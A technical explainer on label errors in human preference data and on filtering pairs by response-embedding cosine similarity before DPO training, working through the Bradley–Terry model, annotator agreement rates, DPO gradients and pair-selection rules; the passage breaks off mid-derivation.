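# Filtering ambiguous preference pairs by response-embedding similarity before direct preference optimisation

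## Preference pairs, label errors and direct preference optimisation

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. It can then write both good and bad answers, so developers usually add a second training stage that relies on comparisons. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the mark make up a preference pair, in which the response marked better is called chosen and the other rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a widely used way of training a model on such pairs.

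Some preference labels are wrong and others are close to arbitrary, particularly when the two responses are nearly alike. One proposed remedy is to measure the similarity of the responses first and have people label only the pairs whose responses differ. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *REAL* using embeddings, which are vectors that a language model computes from a text. Whether this approach makes sense depends on how labels go wrong and how wrong labels affect direct preference optimisation (DPO).

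### How people produce the pairs

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) includes two preference pairs from the same dataset that differ in how easy they are to label. In one, a user asks a chatbot for help setting up an outdoor running routine. The annotator preferred "What kind of running are you interested in?" to "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?", and it is hard to say why. In the other, a user asks for a singer's home address. The choice was easy because one reply refuses and the other supplies an address.

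Researchers collect preference pairs in different ways. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, sampled summaries of Reddit posts from several models and asked hired labellers to rate, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses at once. Ranking four responses gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so this method produces many comparisons for little labelling effort. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a model that offered two replies at each turn.

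Stiennon and colleagues usually collected a single label per comparison so that they could label more comparisons. A dataset built this way records one person's opinion of each pair, so it doesn't show whether a second person would have agreed.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard account of where labels come from is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It assigns each response y to a prompt x a number r(x, y), its reward, meaning its quality in the eyes of the people whose preferences count. The chance that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

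P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Only the reward gap r₁ − r₂ matters. A gap of 3 gives the better response a 95% chance of winning the label. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 0.5 gives 62%, and a gap of 0.1 gives 52.5%. Close to zero the chance is roughly one half plus a quarter of the gap, so as two responses approach equal quality the label approaches a coin toss. No annotator has to be careless for this to happen.

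Bai and colleagues checked the shape of the curve by training a reward model (a model that scores responses) on their crowdworkers' choices and plotting its accuracy on held-out choices against the gap between the two responses' scores. The points lay very near the logistic curve with helpfulness data alone, but the model was slightly under-confident with helpfulness and harmlessness data mixed. This is decent evidence about the crowd on average, but weaker evidence about any single pair, since the gaps came from a model fitted to the same crowd. They also found that accuracy fell when both responses scored highly, partly because two good responses tend to have similar scores. Near-ties presumably become more common as the models that write the responses improve.

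### The DPO loss, term by term

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two steps. Developers first fit a reward model to the labels with the Bradley–Terry formula. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed how to merge the two steps.

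The best solution to the penalised problem has a known form. It multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term is very expensive to compute, but Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss for one pair:

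L = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

Here y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the whole response, which is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens (words or pieces of words). π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before DPO. Each log ratio measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of one response. β sets how strongly the trained model is kept close to the reference model. With a small β, the probabilities have to move further to make the same difference to the loss. The whole difference inside σ is the DPO margin, which measures how much more training has raised the probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. σ turns the margin into a predicted chance that the annotator picks y⁺, and −log makes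 the loss small when that chance is close to 1.

At the start, the model being trained is identical to the reference model, so every margin is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one. The margin becomes 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2), about 0.14, and the loss falls to about 0.626. The calculation uses no separate reward model, or anything else that could distinguish a good label from a bad one.

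### Mistakes, near-ties and disagreement

"Noise" in preference data covers several different things, and a filter that removes one may do nothing about another.

An annotator's mistake is a label that the same person would take back after a more careful look. Some mistakes are slips and point in no particular direction. Others are systematic. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and found that they often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. More labels from the same workers would only confirm that preference. Discussion does seem to clear up a good deal: the researchers on the summarisation project agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% where they had talked the comparison over. (Some of that 95% may be people giving way to their colleagues.)

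A near-tie is a pair with almost no reward gap, like the two questions about running. Even careful annotators will disagree about which response is better, and the model can learn little from either label.

Real disagreement is a separate case, in which each person may see a large gap between two responses but people disagree about which is better. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) worked on a maternal health programme where the model might be instructed to "prioritize older individuals". People can interpret that instruction in many ways, and Kim and colleagues argue that collecting more data is unlikely to settle such questions. Bradley–Terry gives each response a single reward, so it represents an evenly split population exactly as it represents a tie. Yet the two texts may be very different, such as a refusal and a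 full answer to a borderline request.

It is unclear how much real disagreement the standard datasets contain. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the groups they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the held-out group with 69.6% accuracy. The small drop suggests that the groups had similar preferences. But the labellers were about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test, and I expect the general public to differ more.

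Near-ties and disputed pairs are both ambiguous pairs, meaning that competent annotators would often disagree on them. "Label error" is a narrower term for a label opposite to the one most of the relevant population would give.

### How often annotators agree

Two people who label at random agree half the time. The early agreement figures are well above 50% and well below 100%. Stiennon and colleagues also found that agreement depended heavily on difficulty. Agreement between labellers and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers comparing two samples from the same trained model to about 85% for the most proficient labellers comparing a model's summary with a human-written one. Bai and colleagues measured agreement on about 320 examples, which they suspected were unrepresentatively bad.

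These figures are old, and newer ones from human annotators are scarce. *HREF* (2024), an evaluation of instruction following, collected four judgements per pair from 16 annotators who had passed a qualification test. Even with this screening, agreement was only 67.0% overall and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven task categories.

| Source | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Error rate this implies |
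|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | labellers with each other, training data | 72% | 17% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | training labellers with each other | 72.6% | 16% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | held-out labellers with each other | 77.3% | 13% |
| Bai and colleagues | researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% | 25% |
| *HREF* | each annotator with the others | 67.0% | not comparable |

The error rates in the last column are calculated from the agreement rates, assuming that two annotators err independently at the same rate e on every pair. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 72% then corresponds to an error rate of 17%. This is well below the 28% rate of disagreement because an error by either annotator alone makes them disagree. The assumption of a uniform rate is generous. If the disagreement is concentrated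 in near-ties, the average error rate rises towards the disagreement rate, which is its maximum.

In *REAL*, Zhang and colleagues write that 30 to 40% of the pairs in existing human-labelled data are incorrect or ambiguous, citing Stiennon, Ouyang, Bai, Wang and their colleagues. None of the four papers reports that figure directly. Wang and colleagues do give annotator agreement as "about 0.6 to 0.7", which implies 30 to 40% disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues seem to have treated a disagreement rate as the share of pairs that are incorrect or ambiguous. Of the three older studies, only Bai's has a disagreement rate within that range.

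Another experiment in Wang's paper supports the claim better. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on Bai's data in different random orders and averaged the models' reward gaps between the chosen and rejected responses in each pair. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning that the models scored the rejected response higher on average. They then sorted a separate validation set by this average and had GPT-4 relabel it in groups of 500. GPT-4 matched the original label in 95.6% of the group with the largest gaps, 54.4% of pairs with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of the group with the most negative gaps. Ties would have produced a rate near 50%, so the 16.4% rate suggests that labels in the last group were reversed.

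They also divided the training data into tenths by average gap and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. That makes 40% of this one dataset incorrect or ambiguous, with language models as the judges. By this test, the claim in *REAL* fairly describes Bai's data, but it is not an established error rate for preference data in general.

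Recent work on open DPO datasets also mostly uses models to check labels. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran a reward model over five such datasets. In four of them (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), the model scored the chosen response higher in only 70 to 80% of pairs. A mismatch could as easily be an error by the reward model as one in the label, and many of the labels also came from language models.

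### What a wrong label does to training

The gradient is the direction in which a training step moves the model. For one pair, Rafailov and colleagues show that the DPO step is proportional to

β σ(−m) × ( ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) )

where m is the DPO margin. The bracket raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one. σ(−m) is a weight, and it is large when the model ranks the pair against its label.

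At the start of training m is zero for every pair, so every weight is exactly one half. Swapping a label therefore only reverses the sign of the bracket. If a fraction e of the labels are wrong, independently of what the pairs contain, their steps point the wrong way and the average step is (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e times what perfect labels would give. Error rates of 10%, 25% and 40% reduce the average step to 80%, 50% and 20% of its full size. Losses designed for noisy labels divide by the same factor, as *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) does when correcting the gradient for a known error rate.

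A larger learning rate would restore the size of the average step, but it would also enlarge the random scatter. Each wrong pair produces as large a step as each right one, so the average step halves while the scatter stays about the same. Reducing the scatter to the same size relative to the average step then takes roughly four times as many pairs.

As the model learns the true preferences, DPO gives more weight to mislabelled pairs and less to correctly labelled ones. If the model has reached a margin of 3 in the correct direction on pairs of some kind, a correctly labelled pair of that kind has weight σ(−3), or about 0.05, and a mislabelled one has weight σ(3), or about 0.95. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the weight on a mislabelled pair tends to 1 as the model becomes sure of the true preference.

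If the model cannot tell the mislabelled pairs apart from the rest, the pushes from correct and wrong labels balance at a margin of log((1 − e)/e), which is 2.2 for 10% errors and 1.1 for 25%. The model still ranks the responses correctly, but by a smaller margin. This is consistent with Bai and colleagues' finding that their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than did the crowdworkers who had labelled its training data. If the model can tell the mislabelled pairs apart, for instance after seeing them many times, it can memorise the wrong labels individually. Systematic errors, like the preference for dead links, do not average out in either case.

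The evidence conflicts on whether to discard doubtful pairs. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports that reward models trained on Bai's data learned faster and generalised better from clear pairs than from ambiguous ones. It also reports that a language model trained against a reward model built only from clear pairs outperformed one whose reward model was built from all the pairs. Stiennon and colleagues, however, found that their attempts to filter generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones, but including them was still better than omitting them, and dropping the labellers with poor agreement did not help.

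The factor 1 − 2e may explain why both can be right. If an equal number of noisy pairs is added to a set of perfectly labelled ones, the signal grows from 1 to 1 + (1 − 2e) and the scatter grows by a factor of √2. The addition therefore helps if e is below about 29% and hurts if it is above. This assumes that every pair is equally informative apart from its label, but it means that labels that are right two times in three can still do harm in large numbers. Discarding labels that have already been collected gives up some signal, so it helps only when those labels are bad enough. Choosing which pairs to label involves no such loss, because with a fixed budget each doubtful pair takes the place of a clearer one. *REAL* mainly addresses this second decision.

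### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Choosing pairs before anyone labels them requires a measure that uses only the texts. An embedding represents a text as a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token. A hidden state typically contains a few thousand numbers. Zhang and colleagues average the last layer's hidden states over all the tokens of a response, which gives one vector per response, however long the response is.

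Cosine similarity compares two such vectors by multiplying them entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by both vectors' lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5 and their products sum to 24, so their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) score 1 because they point in the same direction and their lengths don't affect the score. Vectors at right angles, such as (3, 4) and (4, −3), score 0, and vectors that point in opposite directions score −1.

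Texts that a model processes in similar ways get similar vectors, so the score reflects subject, wording and format together. The two questions about running would presumably form a close pair, with high similarity, and the refusal and the home address a more distant one. *REAL* calls close pairs "hard" and distant pairs "easy". The score does not measure quality, so the idea that close pairs also have small reward gaps is a hypothesis, which may hold in some datasets and not in others.

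### HH-RLHF and SHP-2

Zhang and colleagues tested the hypothesis on two datasets. One is the data that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic and released as HH-RLHF, where HH stands for helpful and harmless. Its base portion has 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, with responses from a 52-billion-parameter language model. Workers picked the better reply in the helpfulness comparisons. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply, so the other one counts as chosen. Bai and colleagues did not screen workers by agreement, and roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues left out every comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference. HH-RLHF therefore already excludes the pairs that its annotators recognised as near-ties, and the low agreement figures are for the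 remaining pairs. Each prompt has exactly one pair, so a filter can only keep or drop it.

SHP-2 has several responses per prompt, so a filter can choose between them. The prompts are posts from Reddit and similar sites, the responses are the comments underneath, and the full set has 4.8 million pairs. Each comment has a score computed from its positive and negative votes, and the higher-scoring comment in a pair is labelled as chosen, without an annotator comparing the two side by side. Votes presumably also depend on how early a comment appeared and how many people saw it, so label errors here have different causes from a crowdworker's mistakes.

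Zhang and colleagues removed pairs from the Reddit part of SHP-2 if the responses were long or the winning score was less than 1.5 times the losing one. About 35,600 pairs remained, mostly from prompts with three responses and therefore three possible pairs. The 1.5 threshold already filters out near-ties, using votes that would not yet exist in a real labelling project. Any gain from embedding similarity on SHP-2 is therefore in addition to the effect of this filter.

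## Scoring response similarity and choosing which pairs to label

A language model can write far more responses than people have time to compare, and Zhang and colleagues put the cost of labelling at roughly $0.10 to $1 per prompt. Their procedure uses embeddings to choose a single pair per prompt for the annotators:

1. Sample K responses to each prompt from a language model.
2. Pass each response, without the prompt, through the base model, which is the model that DPO will later train.
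3. Average the last layer's hidden states over the response's tokens to get one vector per response.
4. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of responses to the same prompt.
5. Choose one pair by a fixed rule, such as taking the least similar.
6. Send that pair to the annotators and run DPO on the labels that come back.

The base model reads each response once and writes nothing, and the cosines cost almost nothing on top of that.

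Zhang and colleagues scored the pairs separately with each of three small base models, Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters), Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B. They did not carry out step 1 because the responses in HH-RLHF already existed and those in SHP-2 came from Reddit users. Repeated samples from one model are probably more alike than comments by different people, so a project that generates its own responses may have fewer distant pairs to choose from.

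### Why the prompt is left out

In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a post of about 180 words from someone sad that they will never have time to learn everything gets a 20-word reply. The base model reads from left to right, so its hidden states for the post are the same whatever reply follows. An average over the post and reply would therefore be made up mostly of hidden states that are the same for every reply to that post.

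Averaging the post's tokens together with each reply's can make two unrelated replies look nearly identical. For a rough estimate, suppose the post supplies nine tenths of the tokens, and the average vectors for the post and the two replies have the same length and are at right angles to one another. The cosine of the two combined averages is then 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99.

*Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) describes a milder case, in which adding the same seven field-label words to every invoice raised the similarity of the invoices, both within and between categories. This matters for HH-RLHF, whose files store each response together with the conversation that led to it. Anyone who embeds the stored text unchanged will mostly be measuring the conversation.

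One can avoid this dilution and still use the prompt by having the model read the prompt first, then averaging over only the response's tokens. The embedding would then reflect how the response relates to the question. Zhang and colleagues have a different reason for leaving the prompt out altogether. They want similarities that do not change during training.

Their argument starts from Bayes' rule:

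π(y|x) ∝ π(x|y) π(y)

DPO changes π(y|x), the probability of a response given its prompt. Zhang and colleagues assume that it hardly changes π(y), the probability of the response on its own, because the model has already learned that from its large training corpus. The model's final layer turns each hidden state into a score for every token that could come next, then into probabilities. If the probabilities stay the same, the scores can change only by the same constant for every token, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the hidden states either stay the same or all shift in the same way.

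The weak step is the assumption about π(y). The same weights produce both probabilities, and nothing in the DPO loss keeps the prompt-free one fixed, so whether it changes during training is an empirical question. Zhang and colleagues followed 20 response pairs through 6 checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and found that the prompt-free similarities stayed stable. They also report correlations of 0.7 to 0.85 between embeddings from the base and aligned models.

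This evidence is weak. If one pair in twenty drifted badly, a sample of 20 would include none of them more than a third of the time. A correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variation unexplained. All the models had at most 7 billion parameters and trained for one epoch (one pass through the data). Longer training could move the embeddings further.

The method needs the similarity scores to be less stable than the argument implies. Annotators label the pairs once, before DPO begins, and training the model afterwards doesn't make two responses easier for a person to tell apart. Stability matters more if a developer wants to reuse the old scores in a second round of labelling, or cares whether the model still represents the two responses as different late in training.

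### Four rules for choosing a pair

The closest-pair rule picks the pair of responses with the highest cosine similarity, and the most-distant-pair rule picks the pair with the lowest. The random rule, which is the baseline, picks two responses at random. The centroid rule divides the responses into two clusters and picks one typical response from each.

The formal definitions in Zhang and colleagues have their inequality signs reversed. As written, they put the least similar pairs in the "hard" set, which contradicts both the paper's text and its recipe for SHP-2.

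The closest-pair rule comes from contrastive learning, a family of methods that train a model to tell matching examples from non-matching ones. Similar examples are often the most useful in that setting, because the model has to learn finer distinctions to separate them. Zhang and colleagues expected that label errors might cancel this benefit in preference data.

The centroid rule clusters the responses by their embeddings. K-means, the standard method for this, starts with two provisional centres, assigns each response to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats until nothing changes. The rule then picks the response nearest to each centre.

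Suppose someone asks how often to water a basil plant. Response A advises watering when the top of the soil feels dry, response B gives the same advice in other words, and response C recommends watering every Sunday. Suppose also that the cosine similarities are 0.96 for AB, 0.81 for AC and 0.84 for BC. The four rules then select pairs as follows.

| Rule | Pair sent to annotators | Average cosine |
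|---|---|---|
| Closest pair | AB | 0.96 |
| Most distant pair | AC | 0.81 |
| Centroid pair | AC or BC | 0.825 |
| Random pair | AB, AC or BC | 0.87 |

With three responses, one cluster must have two members, here A and B, and the other must have one, here C. The centre of a two-member cluster lies halfway between its members, so A and B are equally near to it and the rule does not determine which to take. If the tie is broken at random, the annotators get AC half the time and BC the other half. So with K = 3, the centroid rule amounts to excluding the closest pair and choosing at random between the other two.

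Zhang and colleagues describe their centroid set as a mixture of the easy and random sets, which is nearly right, except that a true mixture would sometimes include AB. Most of their SHP-2 prompts had three responses, so their good results with this rule are weak evidence about clustering itself. They may only show that dropping the closest pair is enough.

Two implementation details can break this equivalence. Ordinary k-means uses Euclidean distance, so the vectors must be scaled to length 1 for the closest pair by distance to also be the closest by cosine. If the program breaks ties by taking the first response, the result also depends on the order of responses in the dataset. When the best responses are listed first, this rule will unintentionally favour them.

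The rules differ more when K is larger. Suppose five of eight responses give one answer and three give another. The centroid rule would compare a typical example of each answer, whereas the most-distant-pair rule would pick the two responses farthest apart, one of which might be garbled or in the wrong language. The centroid rule can also pick such a response, since one far from all the others may get its own cluster.

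Distance can also consist of differences that nobody wants the model to learn. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, argue that a good pair has a large reward gap and as few other differences as possible. They measured distance by edit distance (the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other) and by the difference in the two responses' log probabilities under the starting model. Their score for a pair is

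(σ(reward gap) − 0.5) / (edit distance + log-probability difference + 1)

They built datasets from 60,000 prompts, trained models on them with DPO, and compared each dataset's properties with the improvement on AlpacaEval, an automated test in which a language model judges responses. Improvement correlated negatively with edit distance (−0.51) and the log-probability difference (−0.55), and positively with the reward gap (0.43) and the combined score (0.59).

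In one of Huang and Goyal's settings, the chosen response always came from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model. After training on these pairs, Llama 3.2 1B's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 14.2% to 10.3%. They found consistent differences in style between the two sources, such as more emojis in the chosen responses, and the trained model copied these differences.

This does not necessarily contradict the advice to pick distant pairs. In most of these datasets a reward model supplied the labels, so close pairs could not confuse a human annotator. The correlations also compare whole datasets, and the datasets with small distances tended to be those whose two responses came from the same model. A fair reading is that distance helps only if it makes labels more reliable, and does harm when it brings in irrelevant differences. Sampling all K responses from one model should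 limit those differences.

Random selection is also a strong baseline. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a method that first chooses prompts on which the model is uncertain, then chooses response pairs with a large gap in the reward implied by the model's own probabilities. The experiments used online DPO, in which the model generates new responses throughout training and a judge labels them. The selective method had little or no advantage in win rate and took about 20 times as long per round of selection. It did help in one case, with a small Gemma model that sometimes lost much of its general ability under random selection.

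Oh and colleagues did not test selection by similarity, and their labels came from reward models and language models, so their result does not show whether the most-distant-pair rule works. It does suggest that comparing the rule only with choosing the closest pairs would be too easy a test.

### One pair per prompt, and filtering before or after labelling

For HH-RLHF, which has one pair per prompt, Zhang and colleagues ignored the labels, sorted all the pairs by cosine similarity, and called the more similar half hard and the less similar half easy. They used a random half of the dataset as the baseline. Each half had about 21,000 training pairs for harmlessness or 22,000 for helpfulness.

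This variant selects prompts as well as pairs. Replies to a request for a story can differ much more than replies to a request for the capital of France, so the less similar half probably contains more open-ended prompts. A model trained on it might improve because of the prompts rather than better labels. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite it as a reason for the SHP-2 experiment, in which every rule works from the same prompts.

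A developer can sort the pairs by similarity before or after labelling. A developer with 20,000 unlabelled pairs and money for 10,000 labels can label the less similar half and discard only unlabelled text, which is cheap. If annotators have already labelled all 20,000, dropping the more similar half saves no money on labelling and throws away 10,000 labels, many of them correct.

The HH-RLHF experiment compares halves of equal size, which is the relevant comparison for someone who can label only a fixed number of pairs. Someone who already has all the labels needs to know whether training on the less similar half beats training on the full dataset. That is a harder test to pass, because even fairly noisy labels can be worth keeping.

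Embeddings are also less necessary for filtering after labelling. Vote counts, confidence ratings, repeat labels or a trained reward model may be available by then, and these give more direct evidence of whether a label is right.

### Why close responses should be hard to label

The case for the filter can be made more exact. The calculation here is an illustration with assumed numbers, not a published result. Scale every embedding to length 1, and suppose that the reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance between embeddings:

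|r₁ − r₂| ≤ L × ‖e₁ − e₂‖

For vectors of length 1 with cosine c, the distance is √(2 − 2c). The largest possible reward gap is therefore L√(2 − 2c). Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator gives the label opposite to the majority's with probability σ(−gap), where the gap is taken as positive. A cap on the gap puts a floor under the rate of label error:

label error ≥ σ( −L√(2 − 2c) )

With L = 5, a cosine of 0.99 corresponds to a distance of 0.14 and a gap of at most 0.71, so at least 33% of labels on such pairs would be errors. At a cosine of 0.80, the distance is 0.63, the gap can be as large as 3.2, and the minimum error rate is only 4%. These minimum rates depend heavily on L, which measures how sharply quality can change between neighbouring texts.

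| Cosine | Distance | Minimum label error, L = 2 | L = 5 | L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 43% | 33% | 6% |
| 0.96 | 0.28 | 36% | 20% | 0.3% |
| 0.80 | 0.63 | 22% | 4% | under 0.001% |

For the basil example with L = 5, the floor is 20% for AB and about 4% for AC. Annotators could still get AC right less than 96% of the time. People may think watering when the soil is dry and watering every Sunday are equally good advice, in which case the label on AC would be random despite the distance between the responses. If the assumption about L holds, close pairs are ambiguous, but distant pairs may be ambiguous too.

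Still, distant pairs can be expected to be clearer on average, for the following reason. In a linear model of quality, a response's reward is a weighted sum of its embedding's entries, r = w·e. The reward gap between two responses is then the length of w, times the distance between their embeddings, times the cosine of the angle between w and the difference of the embeddings. If the responses differ only in ways that annotators do not care about, the angle is 90 degrees and the gap is zero at any distance. But if the angles are much the same for close and distant pairs, the typical gap grows in proportion to the distance. Experiments are needed to show how well this model describes real responses.

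The assumption of a moderate L can fail too. Inserting "not" in an instruction may reverse its value while barely moving the embedding, and a few such cases would require a very large L. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) gives a more general reason for caution. It compares three vectors for the same sentence: the average over its tokens, the vector of a special summary token, and the vector of a randomly chosen token. The cosines between these vectors did not predict how they would compare on language tasks. This evidence is indirect, because it compares representations of one sentence rather than two responses, but it suggests that cosine can miss information that the vectors contain.

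### Which model should supply the embeddings

The base model's own hidden states are the obvious choice for response embeddings, since the developer already has the model. The main alternative is a sentence encoder, a model trained further to give texts of similar meaning similar vectors. This training is usually contrastive, meaning it pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes others apart. Current embedding models such as BGE, GTE and E5 are larger or newer sentence encoders, and some, like SFR-Embedding-Mistral, start from a language model with 7 billion parameters.

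Plain language models have a known defect called anisotropy, where their vectors crowd into a narrow part of the space. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested nineteen models on seven datasets of sentence pairs. Randomly paired sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 with GPT-2 and 0.954 with RoBERTa, but 0.696 with E5-large and 0.016 with all-mpnet-base, a widely used sentence encoder.

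If each vector is the sum of a part that all texts share and a part of its own, with these parts all at right angles to one another, an average cosine of 0.996 means that the shared part is about 16 times as long as the individual part. Differences between texts then have to show up in the third decimal place of the cosine.

A few entries with very large values often cause the trouble. The vectors (100, 1, −1) and (100, −1, 1) have a cosine of 0.9996, although two of their three entries have opposite signs. Parupudi found that measures less sensitive to large values did better on crowded models. One of these replaces each vector's entries with their ranks and correlates the ranks, which gives 0.5 for the two vectors above. On the nine crowded models, this measure agreed with human judgements or labels better than cosine did, improving rank correlation by 0.053 on average. On the ten well-spread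 models, the best alternative to cosine improved it by only 0.001.

Nearly all the plain language models tested were crowded, including Pythia-410M, a smaller relative of one of the models that Zhang and colleagues used. Training for similarity usually helped, but E5-Mistral was crowded despite it. Parupudi suggests computing the share of the total variance that lies in the single most variable entry, and being wary of cosine when that share is above 1%. Removing the few dominant directions from the vectors restored most of what cosine had lost, so a developer can keep the base model and repair its similarities with little extra work.

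*Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that letting every token in a small Llama model attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones raised the similarity between unrelated words instead of lowering it. The paper recommends combining this bidirectional attention with contrastive training rather than using it alone.

The method used to combine hidden states into one vector also matters. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examines Mamba, a language model that carries a running summary of the text from token to token. For ten sentences on unrelated topics, the final summaries had an average cosine of 0.9999, while averaging the same model's outputs over all tokens gave 0.453. This supports averaging, as Zhang and colleagues do, but averaged vectors can still be too similar. In the invoice study, those from DeBERTa, an older language model, had mean cosines of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with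 0.3 to 0.5 for a sentence encoder.

On this evidence, a trained embedding model is the better default for measuring similarity of meaning. But the tests mostly use single sentences, while responses can run to several paragraphs, and many small encoders cut off their input after 512 tokens. More importantly, none of these studies tests which embedding best predicts label errors in preference data. A good encoder gives similar vectors to a curt reply and a friendly one that say the same thing, but annotators may firmly prefer one of them. The base model's hidden states may keep more of these differences. They also come from the model that DPO will change, which is relevant to harms not caused by wrong labels.

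### Ranks and fixed thresholds

The same cosine means different things in different models, so a simple cut-off is a poor replacement for this procedure. Discarding every pair with a cosine above 0.9, for example, would remove nearly all pairs with GPT-2 and very few with all-mpnet-base.

The problem remains among models built for similarity. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) ran six encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had already rated for similarity. A threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with one encoder and 84.5% with another. The average human rating of pairs with a cosine near 0.8 ranged from 0.189 to 0.763 across encoders, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet all six put the pairs in a similar order, and their rank correlations with the human ratings were between 0.81 and 0.86.

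Similarity thresholds also depend on the encoder in studies of code and idioms. In *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026), a cosine of 0.71 indicates a strong match between pieces of code with BGE-small, while the figure for E5-small is about 0.92. *G-IdiomAlign* (2026) compares two encoders on 18,785 pairs of idioms from different languages. At the same threshold, the encoders keep very different numbers of pairs, but their rankings have a correlation of 0.784.

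Zhang and colleagues' rules avoid the problem because they depend only on the order of the similarities. Applying the same increasing function to every cosine would not change which pair is most distant or which pairs fall in the less similar half. With K = 3, the same is true of the centroid rule, provided that the clustering groups the closest pair together.

The order of similarity scores varies less between embedding models than the raw values do, but it still varies. Tacheny took every combination of two sentence pairs and found that two encoders ranked the pairs differently in 8% to 15% of cases, depending on the encoders. The choice of embedding model will therefore sometimes change which pair is sent to annotators, most often when two cosines are nearly equal, as with AC and BC in the basil example.

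The error floors in the earlier table are likewise specific to one embedding model. If all of a model's cosines lie between 0.98 and 1, no two vectors are more than 0.2 apart, so a reward gap of 3 anywhere in the data requires an L of at least 15. A cosine of 0.99 from that model is then no longer strong evidence of ambiguity. Tacheny addresses the general problem through calibration, fitting an increasing function that turns each encoder's cosines into human similarity ratings. A developer could fit the function to annotator agreement instead, but would first need pairs that several people had labelled.

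Ranking always selects something, even when no pair is worth labelling. If a prompt gets three almost identical responses, the most distant of the three pairs still goes to the annotators. Likewise, keeping the less similar half of a dataset removes the other half whether 5% or 60% of the pairs are ambiguous. One remedy is to choose the most distant pair for each prompt, sort the chosen pairs by similarity across all prompts, and skip, say, the most similar tenth. The fraction to skip is still a guess until someone checks how often annotators disagree about the pairs near the cutoff.

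## What the experiments show about label errors and trained models

If the reasoning behind the distant-pair rule is right, close pairs should have more label errors, and models trained on distant pairs should perform better. Zhang and colleagues checked the labels in one small experiment and the models in a larger series of training runs.

### GPT-4's agreement with the original labels

The label test used 200 HH-RLHF pairs from the more similar half, 200 from the less similar half and 200 drawn at random. The halves came from the embeddings of all three base models. GPT-4 picked the better response in each pair, and it agreed with the original labels least often in the more similar half and most often in the less similar half. The paper shows the agreement rates only as bars in a chart and doesn't give the numbers in the text.

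Samples of 200 can detect only fairly large differences. If GPT-4 agrees with about 65% of the labels, the difference in agreement rate between two such samples has a 90% margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

A bigger difficulty is that GPT-4 makes mistakes too. Suppose the original labels are wrong at rate e, GPT-4 is wrong at rate g, and the two kinds of mistake are independent. The formula for agreement between two annotators then becomes

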